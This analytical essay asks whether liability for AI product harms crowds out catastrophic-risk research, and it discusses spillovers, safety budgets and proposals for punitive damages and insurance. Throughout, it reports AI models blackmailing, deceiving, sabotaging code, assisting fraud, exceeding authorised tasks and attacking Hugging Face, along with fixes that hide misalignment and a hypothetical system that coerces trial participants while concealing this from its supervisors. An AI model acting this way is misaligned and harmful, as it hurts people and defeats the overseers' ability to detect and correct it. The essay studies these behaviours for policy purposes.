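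Other attempts to make good behavior carry over to new situations have worked less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well. The model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. When tested as an agent, it did not differ significantly from a model without this training, or from one trained on stories about AI systems behaving badly.

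Distance from the training material may help explain such results. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that learn one kind of bad behavior and then misbehave more widely. In all twelve settings, training affected a model's answer less when the model's internal representation of the prompt was less similar to those of the training examples. If good behavior spreads in the same way, training on everyday chats will help least in the unfamiliar situations where loss of control is most worrying.

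A model's earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two models different written principles and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. How far product training carries over may therefore depend on alignment research the firm has already done.

### When a fix hides the fault

A lawsuit is about a particular failure, so it gives the firm a reason to stop that failure. Critics of the optimistic view reply that the firm can do this without fixing the cause. Weil, for example, worries that liability would remove the small warning incidents but not the danger. Falling injury rates similarly misled BP's managers before the Texas City explosion.

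Anthropic's work provides a direct test. The researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the blackmail test and trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in them. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's reasons, it fell to about 3%.

But training on scenarios like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of it. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

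The same experiments also partly support the optimists. Training on the advice chats matched the best results of the obvious fix with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the wider audit. A firm that knows about the broader method may choose it because it is more efficient. No court required the research behind the method, but Anthropic has published it, so its competitors can use it too.

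Removing visible misbehavior from training data can also fail to prevent misalignment. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers had one model produce examples of an agent at work, with instructions that encouraged harmful actions. They then deleted the harmful actions and trained other models on what remained, but those models still became misaligned as agents. Results on tests of toxic language, gender bias and truthfulness worsened by similar amounts for all the models in the experiment, including those that behaved much better as agents. A firm that ran only these tests of product harm could not have identified the dangerous models.

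The work on blackmail also did not address every failure of that kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other such failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### What safety benchmarks measure

If product safety and alignment were one problem, models that did well on tests of one should do well on tests of the other. The first large study of this kind, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined the related question of whether safety tests measured safety at all. It scored a few dozen models on general ability and compared that ranking with their rankings on standard safety tests, or *benchmarks*. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety tests.

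| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

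About half of the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. They call it *safetywashing* when a developer presents a gain in ability as progress on safety.

Product harms differ in whether making models more capable reduces them. A firm facing lawsuits over false answers could raise its TruthfulQA score just by building a more capable model, which it wanted to do anyway. That work would not help alignment research, and the lawsuits would not be the reason for any resources it used. Flattery got worse as models became more capable, so a firm that wanted less of it had to work on it specifically.

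Those results are from 2024, and later findings conflict on how closely different kinds of safety are related. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behavior, from protecting privacy to long-term sabotage. Models that did well on one usually did well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Strategic deception had the strongest correlation with this factor, which favors the view that alignment is one problem. But self-preservation, which matters a great deal for loss of control, was almost unrelated to it.

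Part of this pattern reflects general capability, since the factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a measure of it. Petrova and Burden also warn that developers may simply train for all of these behaviors at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern across OpenAI's models, with an average correlation of 0.11 between alignment tests.

The design of the tests could explain some of the difference. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently, and in some cases sharing a format made rankings more alike than sharing a subject did. One widely reported measure of bias correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other tests of bias. Petrova and Burden used one format and one AI judge throughout, while OpenAI's tests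 came from many sources.

Tests of AI agents are not interchangeable either. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first at not carrying out harmful tasks but last at recognising when another agent's actions were harmless, because it judged nearly all of them unsafe. In a wider group of 21 models, those with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. This pattern may not hold in a larger group, since 21 models is a small sample and a different pattern in the same study disappeared when the researchers added more models.

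A good score on product safety is therefore weak evidence that a model would stay under control. The training experiments are more informative about premise 3, because they change one thing and measure what else changes.

### Which kinds of work support premise 3

Name filters, copyright filters, age checks and disclaimers support the weaker claim, that work on product harms doesn't help catastrophic-risk research. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures affect deception, but there is little reason to expect it, because they don't change the model itself. They also take few resources from alignment research, so they are poor evidence for the stronger claim, that work on product harms displaces catastrophic-risk research.

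When a firm retrains a model only against close copies of the failure in a complaint, it uses researchers and computing power that catastrophic-risk research also needs, learns little that carries over to that research, and may hide a warning sign. Training a model in honesty and judgment across many situations can also help with catastrophic risk, because in OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments it reduced cheating, deception or blackmail as well. This broader training could still delay other alignment work at a busy laboratory, but it would improve the model's alignment somewhat.

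Monitoring and pre-release testing can catch both product harms and catastrophic risks, depending on what the firm looks for. During the training of Claude 4, the same alignment checks found both the blackmail and a greater willingness to follow harmful instructions, which is a product risk. The kind of monitoring that OpenAI now uses to catch rogue agents could also flag a suicidal user. A firm that has built such a system for product harms can look for loss of control at a lower cost, but liability for product harms doesn't give it a reason to do so.

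Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could also help with both product harms and catastrophic risks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used internal measurements to predict, before training, which prompts a harmful dataset would affect. A developer could use similar measurements to check whether retraining a model to fix one product harm would cause problems elsewhere in its behavior. But a firm that needs to fix a chatbot before a trial has faster options, so lawsuits over product harms probably add little to this research.

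The claim that work on product harms displaces catastrophic-risk research remains largely unproven. Displacement is most plausible for management attention and pre-release testing time, which outsiders can't easily observe. In the clearest public case of an AI firm moving staff after an incident, OpenAI did the opposite and assigned more people to security, safety and alignment after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

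## Who pays for catastrophic-risk research when liability does not

If liability gives AI firms little reason to study catastrophic risks, that research depends on other motives and other funders. Premise 4 is that these do not provide enough. AI firms publish much more on alignment than on the harms people sue them over, which is some evidence against the claim that lawsuits steer their research. But they probably still do far less alignment research than would be worthwhile for society.

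### Why each firm leaves the research to others

Alignment research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, and Trout notes that economists find more spillovers from these than from other kinds of asset. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, writes that competitors may easily copy or reverse-engineer an alignment tool once it is released. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months.

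The costs of this research are largely fixed and come early. An experiment costs the same whether the firm later applies the result to one model or to fifty, and the firm pays before it knows whether the idea works. Trout stresses that the field is young and dates the science of controlling untrustworthy AI systems to a paper from 2024.

Catastrophic-risk research can make a disaster less likely, but customers cannot see that one developer's yearly chance of causing one has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

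In the earlier example, a firm worth $100 billion could spend $28 million a year to halve its risk of a trillion-dollar disaster. Suppose there are five such firms, each with the same risk, and all can use what any one of them discovers. The research is then worth $2.5 billion a year to society instead of $500 million, because it halves the risk at all five. But it is still worth only $25 million a year to the firm that pays for it, which is less than the $28 million cost, so every firm turns it down.

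The table shows the most that firms would pay each year for a result that all five could use. "Full liability" means that a court always holds the firm liable and the firm can always pay.

| | One firm paying alone | Five firms sharing the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability as in the earlier example | $25 million | $125 million |
| Full liability | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

Only the last figure equals the value to society. Either full liability or cost-sharing alone would get the $28 million programme funded. A $200 million programme would need full liability, because under the existing rules it would save the five firms only $125 million between them. A $1 billion programme would need both full liability and cost-sharing.

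Even under full liability, each firm would prefer another to pay for the research. But three weeks without it would add more to a firm's expected liability than the programme costs in a year, so firms would probably not wait long before funding it.

Competition adds a cost that the table leaves out. Suppose a firm moves its best researchers to the programme, finishes a product late and loses $600 million in sales to its rivals. Society loses much less, because the customers buy from the rivals instead. But even a fully liable firm would now refuse to run the programme, because it would give up $628 million to save $500 million. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without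 him.

### Research that is not a public good

A firm can keep a discovery secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some good reasons to do so, such as not helping attackers get around a safeguard. Secrecy stops rivals from benefiting, but it does not increase the $25 million that the research saves the firm. It helps the firm only if customers or regulators reward it for being safer than its competitors. Secrecy also wastes money, because if all five firms did the same research in secret, they would spend $140 million a year on something they could have had for $28 million.

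Research that makes a model more useful can pay for itself. Delaney and colleagues point out that training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a safety technique. It also made the models more helpful. In the example, a firm would fund the programme if it added a little over $3 million a year to the firm's profit.

Some research is specific to one model. When a developer tests a model for deception before release, the results are of little use to a competitor with a different model. Competition and weak liability can explain why a firm would do too little of this testing, but spillovers cannot. Trout cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after release.

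### What AI firms study

If lawsuits steered research, we would expect firms to publish a lot about the harms that lead to lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as "hallucinations", "misinformation" and "copyright law".

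Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers matched, or about 4%, after adjusting for papers with authors at several institutions. The table gives some of the subjects.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright and attribution | 2 | 3 |

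The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation, usually before release. The mismatch between research and lawsuits was clearest in copyright, where Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 suits against AI developers by then and two company papers. They found no company or university papers on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.AI.

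Strauss and colleagues think that firms neglect the harms of products already in use and pay too much attention to speculative future dangers. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that liability deprives catastrophic-risk research of resources.

The figures are strong evidence that lawsuits had not turned company research toward product harms by early 2025. They are weaker evidence about total effort, because a firm can work hard on a product harm without publishing. For example, filters and age limits were common responses to complaints, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole collection. A firm also has a legal reason not to publish a study of the harm it is being sued over. Most of the injury suits against OpenAI came after March 2025, so the pattern may have changed.

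"Alignment" is also a broad label. Strauss and colleagues use it for any work that makes a model helpful and harmless, much of which is ordinary product improvement. Delaney and colleagues looked more narrowly for papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
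|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

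The largest research subject is also the one that most improves a chatbot. Delaney and colleagues attribute this pattern to companies' interest in reputation, regulation and usefulness. They expected firms to remain reluctant to build misaligned models for study, partly because the findings could be used against the firms in a negligence suit.

These counts are out of date, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. Anthropic's work on blackmail and OpenAI's monitoring of its agents both fall under subjects near the bottom of the table.

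Across the field, researchers have moved toward work that is useful sooner. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share about attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subject, fell from 18% to 1%. These are shares of a growing total, so the number of theoretical papers may have fallen much less.

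### How much they do

AI firms do not publish safety budgets. The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). That week may not have been typical.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that the share may understate the effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Counting people avoids this problem but gives a similar impression. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related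 jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

The trend at each firm is harder to establish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used a language model to sort 378 publications by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. OpenAI has faced the most lawsuits over chatbots, so its rising share is weak evidence against the idea that lawsuits displace safety research. It is weak because the method does not separate catastrophic risk from product safety. A commenter also objected that firms rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research.

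### Why firms fund it without being made to

Belief that AI poses large-scale risks is probably the most important motive for companies to fund catastrophic-risk research. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing such risks was an important reason for founding all three companies they studied. Strauss and colleagues blame the same beliefs, along with commercial interests, for drawing company research away from everyday harms. No lawsuit had given these firms a reason to study power-seeking, and few customers were asking about it. But Delaney and colleagues left values out of their forecasts because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew.

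Staff can hold a firm to its founders' beliefs by leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's alignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and accused his former employer of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted other engineers too, according to Fortune. Firms that compete for scarce researchers therefore have some reason to fund the work those researchers care about. OpenAI still disbanded Leike's team, which never received the computing power it had been promised, Fortune (2024) reported.

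Firms also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American reactor owners realised that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. Trout describes how they set up a body to police one another, which raised safety standards across the industry over time. But a shared reputation is itself a public good, because a careless firm benefits from the care of the others. The reactor owners organised only after an accident, and they had the backing of federal regulators.

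Fear of regulation works in a similar way, though some firms say they want more regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments must now do more than require companies to publish their safety practices. Laws that make competitors spend on safety help a firm that already spends heavily on it.

Customers want agents that do what they are told, so customer demand overlaps with alignment more than it did when chatbots only answered questions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

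This was a costly decision for a company racing its competitors, and it shows that alignment results can stop a release. OpenAI's motives are harder to separate, because businesses would not want to buy such an agent, the attack on Hugging Face was two months old, and 15 states had already warned OpenAI about its testing. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

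Anthropic's decision that month is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Amodei (November 2026), the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had earlier said it would pause AI development only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, so even a short unilateral delay went further than its stated position.

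The delay may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on how Anthropic's safety researchers use the time and whether competitors follow.

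Even a firm with strong convictions may not fund long-term research. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team stopped trying to explain neural networks fully and turned to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. The reasons the team gave do not include lawsuits over product harms. The change is sensible if dangerous systems may arrive soon, but it means that one of the companies most likely to fund full explanation has moved away from it. A public good model predicts that firms will neglect this kind of slow, uncertain research.

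### Governments and charities

Public and charitable money matters most for research that no firm has a reason to do. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress without such funding on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design.

The best-known grant programmes are small. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project that July with £15 million, and had raised the fund to £27 million by February 2026 with help from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Together the two programmes total roughly $75 million. The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware. That is over 8,000 times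 as much, although grants pay for researchers rather than data centres and need not be nearly as large.

Companies fund the Alignment Project alongside governments. This arrangement resembles the right-hand column of the five-firm table, where firms share the cost of research that all of them can use. Contributions are voluntary, so a developer that gives nothing can still read the results for free.

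Charitable funding could grow quickly, because the AI boom has created large fortunes. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", but did not say how it would split the money. Even 1% of the pledge would be more than three times the two grant programmes combined. But the foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it is not a fully independent funder of research that might show OpenAI should slow down.

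### Whether there is too little

An economist would ask whether more research would be worth its cost to society. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to estimating this. It models a laboratory that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving some of the customers' share to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with.

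If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, reducing its probability by 11 percentage points would be worth $110 billion. This result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. But even a tenth of that benefit would exceed the cost of any safety programme that AI firms are known to run.

In a 2023 survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority. When the question mentioned biased AI as an example of such research, that share barely changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that the researchers considered catastrophic risks especially neglected. A change of wording is weak evidence for this, and the survey predates most of the work described above.

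In its 2026 reviews, METR applies a more practical standard by asking whether a developer knows enough to show that its models are safe. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

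An earlier report from Anthropic had a similar weakness. The company argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of a junior researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Apparently no better test existed, though one would have been useful to every developer.

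There is too little catastrophic-risk research by each of these standards. Premise 4 is therefore probably true, although the other motives lead to much more research than a purely profit-seeking firm would do.

The share of the shortfall due to weak liability depends on the size of the disaster. In the five-firm example, the research is worth 100 times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Spillovers account for a factor of five, because four other firms also benefit. Limited liability accounts for a factor of 20, because the firm expects to pay only a twentieth of the harm it causes. The table repeats the calculation for richer firms, with the same 50% chance that a court would hold the firm liable. Its last row uses an estimate, cited by Friedman, that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

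| Value of each firm | Cost of the disaster | Gap due to limited liability | Gap due to spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 20 times | 5 times |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 2 times | 5 times |
| $1 trillion | $16 trillion | 32 times | 5 times |

Spillovers matter more than limited liability when a firm could pay for a loss in full, but limited liability matters more when the loss is on the scale of a pandemic. The first case fits Trout's view that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. Competition makes both problems worse, though nobody can calculate by how much. It may also be the largest obstacle to pre-release testing, where spillovers hardly apply.

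None of these gaps comes from liability for product harms. If courts stopped hearing defamation and injury claims against AI firms, the disaster research in the example would still cost the firm $28 million and be worth $25 million to it. Ending those claims would help only if it freed researchers or managers the firm could not otherwise spare, and even then the firm might well assign them to its next product.

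## Proposals to make liability reach catastrophic risk

An AI firm undervalues catastrophic-risk research partly because it could never pay for all the damage a catastrophe would cause, and partly because its rivals benefit from the research for free. Weil wants courts to address the first problem by awarding punitive damages for near misses. Trout would require developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a single insurer, which would gain from any research that made the developers safer. Friedman would make each firm liable for part of the damages that a rival could not pay.

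### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect full damages for a large enough disaster, so Weil proposes punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay these damages for the catastrophe it had risked, in addition to compensating the victims.

His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into enrolling without telling its supervisors, and some become seriously ill. The system is misaligned, and its developer could not have been confident before release that its failure would be so limited.

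Take again the firm worth $100 billion that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and suppose for simplicity that a court would always hold it liable. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage, so it expects to pay $100 million a year, and the other $900 million goes uncollected. If near misses happen once in ten years on average, each one has to bring in ten years of that shortfall:

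award = uncollected expected loss ÷ chance of a near miss = $900 million ÷ 0.1 = $9 billion

If near misses happen only once in a hundred years, the award is $90 billion, almost the whole value of the firm.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a more general formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensation the developer should have expected to owe. If the only compensable harm is a near miss that had a one-in-ten chance of happening, CT is a tenth of what its victims are owed. Those victims together receive ten times N, which is the $9 billion above. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the small harm is related to the large one.

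Weil's own worked example does not divide the expected loss by the chance of a near miss. In it, 100 people in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each person $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That is enough only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the right total award would be $20 billion.

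### What the awards would do for research

With these awards in force, halving the disaster risk would save the firm $500 million a year, made up of $50 million in damages for the disaster itself and $450 million in punitive damages. That is ten times what the same research would save the firm without the awards, and it equals the whole benefit to society of making this one firm safer.

The firm gets the full saving only if juries recognise that the risk has fallen. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each whether the system is capable of it and how likely it would be to try. The total expected harm is only a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed something. A firm with safer models would want tests good enough to prove they are safer, so the awards could encourage research on testing as well as alignment.

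These proposals would not address spillovers, so a discovery that four rivals could also use would still be worth only $500 million a year to the firm that paid for it. Weil recommends prizes, subsidies and philanthropy to deal with spillovers.

### Fewer warnings, same danger

If a firm halves the number of near misses without making a disaster less likely, Weil's formula doubles the punitive award for each remaining near miss, so the firm's expected punitive damages stay the same. The formula no longer has this effect once the award is more than the firm can pay.

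| How often near misses happen | Award needed | Most the firm could pay | Expected punitive damages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $9 billion | $100 billion | $900 million |
| Once in 100 years | $90 billion | $100 billion | $900 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $900 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |

A firm that moved from the top row to the bottom one without changing its risk of disaster would save $800 million a year, while halving that risk would save it only $500 million. So if suppressing warnings is cheap enough, the awards could make hiding a problem more profitable than halving the risk.

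Weil concedes this danger and intends the last part of his formula to prevent it. EP measures how much the precautions that prevent the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP for all the compensable harms the developer might cause.

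Suppose half of a firm's near misses involve agents that evade control, with an EP of 1, and half involve dangerous instructions that a simple filter would have blocked, with an EP of 0.2. If victims' losses are similar in both, the average EP is 0.6. The $9 billion award then becomes $15 billion for an agent that evades control and $3 billion for a filter failure. The expected total is unchanged, but the firm has five times as much reason to prevent loss of control, whose causes matter most, as to prevent filter failures.

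A jury would still have to know which precautions address the cause, and even researchers often find this difficult. For example, Anthropic's training on close copies of its blackmail test could have been mistaken for a real solution until wider audits showed that it wasn't.

The formula also would not work for a system that causes a catastrophe without warning. Weil said on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024) that courts may not need to see any near misses, as long as developers expect a dangerous system to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. He accepts that other policies would be necessary if developers could be confident that no near miss would come first.

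### Objections from Trout and from advocates of regulation

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation, such as the 200 in Weil's drug trial. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that relaxing these limits would affect all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that courts are unlikely to do this on their own and would prefer that legislatures did. A statute would give developers notice of what they might owe, which could answer part of the constitutional objection.

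Trout's other objections are practical. Harms closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely. With such an unclear signal, a firm might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety measures.

Weil replies that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a firm responds to what it expects to pay. This is true for a $9 billion award. If half of juries award nothing and half award $18 billion, the firm still expects to pay $9 billion. It isn't true for the $90 billion award. If half of juries award nothing and half award $180 billion, the firm expects to pay only $50 billion, because plaintiffs can collect at most $100 billion. Random errors therefore lower the firm's expected payment in the cases where near misses are rare.

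Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. A jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail, but Weil's rules limit that advantage. The experts must estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. They can use the failure to help identify which dangers to examine and what the developer should have known, but they may not raise their estimate just because something went wrong.

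Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that regulation should be the main way to govern frontier AI and that tort law should fill the gaps. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that creates no precedent. Judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for enormous losses. The firms that release models most eagerly may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of what economists call the *winner's curse*, and large damages would not deter a firm that was sure it would never owe them.

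Because courts are slow, Weil again proposes a statute that sets the rules in advance. He proposes compulsory insurance as a check on overconfident firms. A regulator would determine how much harm a system could do, and the developer could release it only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. This would give a sceptical insurer a say in the decision. Weil would also let a developer go without insurance if its investors put up enough capital.

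In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan adds an objection that applies especially to awards as large as Weil's. A developer that expects to lose a ruinous case may take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. For an AI firm, this could mean developing more capable systems even faster. The awards would also make a near miss extremely expensive to admit. OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face within days, but it might have been much less forthcoming if the admission could have cost it $9 billion.

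Ramakrishnan suggests ways to penalize developers that don't investigate and report risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and report it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failure. A firm might also face penalties for not using a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. These rules would give developers a reason to investigate, which is an important part of catastrophic-risk research, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they could outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant. He concludes that the law must require investigation before anyone is hurt.

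### One insurer for the major developers

The insurance mandate Trout prefers would cover only catastrophes and encourage the major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. It would also bar a firm from meeting the requirement through a captive insurer, which would pay claims with the firm's own money.

An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), set out liability rules to go with compulsory insurance. They would apply to "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not it had been careless. With only one possible defendant for each event, insurers would spend less on litigation and could offer more cover.

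Competing insurers would have the same spillover problem as the developers, which is the reason to prefer a single insurer. If one insurer paid for a discovery, its rivals would pay out less in claims too, and a customer could take its safety advice and then switch to a cheaper policy. An insurer that covered every major developer would keep the benefit.

Suppose five firms like the one in the example must each carry $200 billion of cover. Trout doubts that limits above roughly this level would make firms more careful. Their insurer expects to pay $200 million a year for each firm, or $1 billion in total. A discovery that halved the risk at all five would save it $500 million a year, so it would have good reason to fund the $28 million research programme. Even with $20 billion of cover per firm, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide, the discovery would save $50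 million a year and the programme would still be worthwhile.

The insurer would have no record of past losses, so Trout expects it to model the possible causes of a disaster and inspect its customers, as nuclear insurers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident that insurers could measure such uncertain and unprecedented risks, and note that some scholars think insurers seldom monitor customers well. A monopoly insurer could also overcharge, so Trout suggests that regulators control its premiums or that the developers own it. Developers who owned the insurer would share its losses, which would give them a reason to inspect one another, but they might also agree to keep premiums and standards low.

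Limiting liability to $200 billion would also lead the developers and their insurer to ignore four-fifths of a trillion-dollar loss. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can pay, so a limit well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. This is right for the $100 billion firm, but the same limit would reduce a $1 trillion firm's liability for such a loss by 80%, so the limit would have to rise with the size of the firm.

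### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave American nuclear power a similar system. In the version Trout and colleagues describe, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, reactor owners collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest.

One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on cover for harm to third parties. It inspects plants and sends recommendations to their owners. Utilities also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and share good practice among them. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. This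 led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

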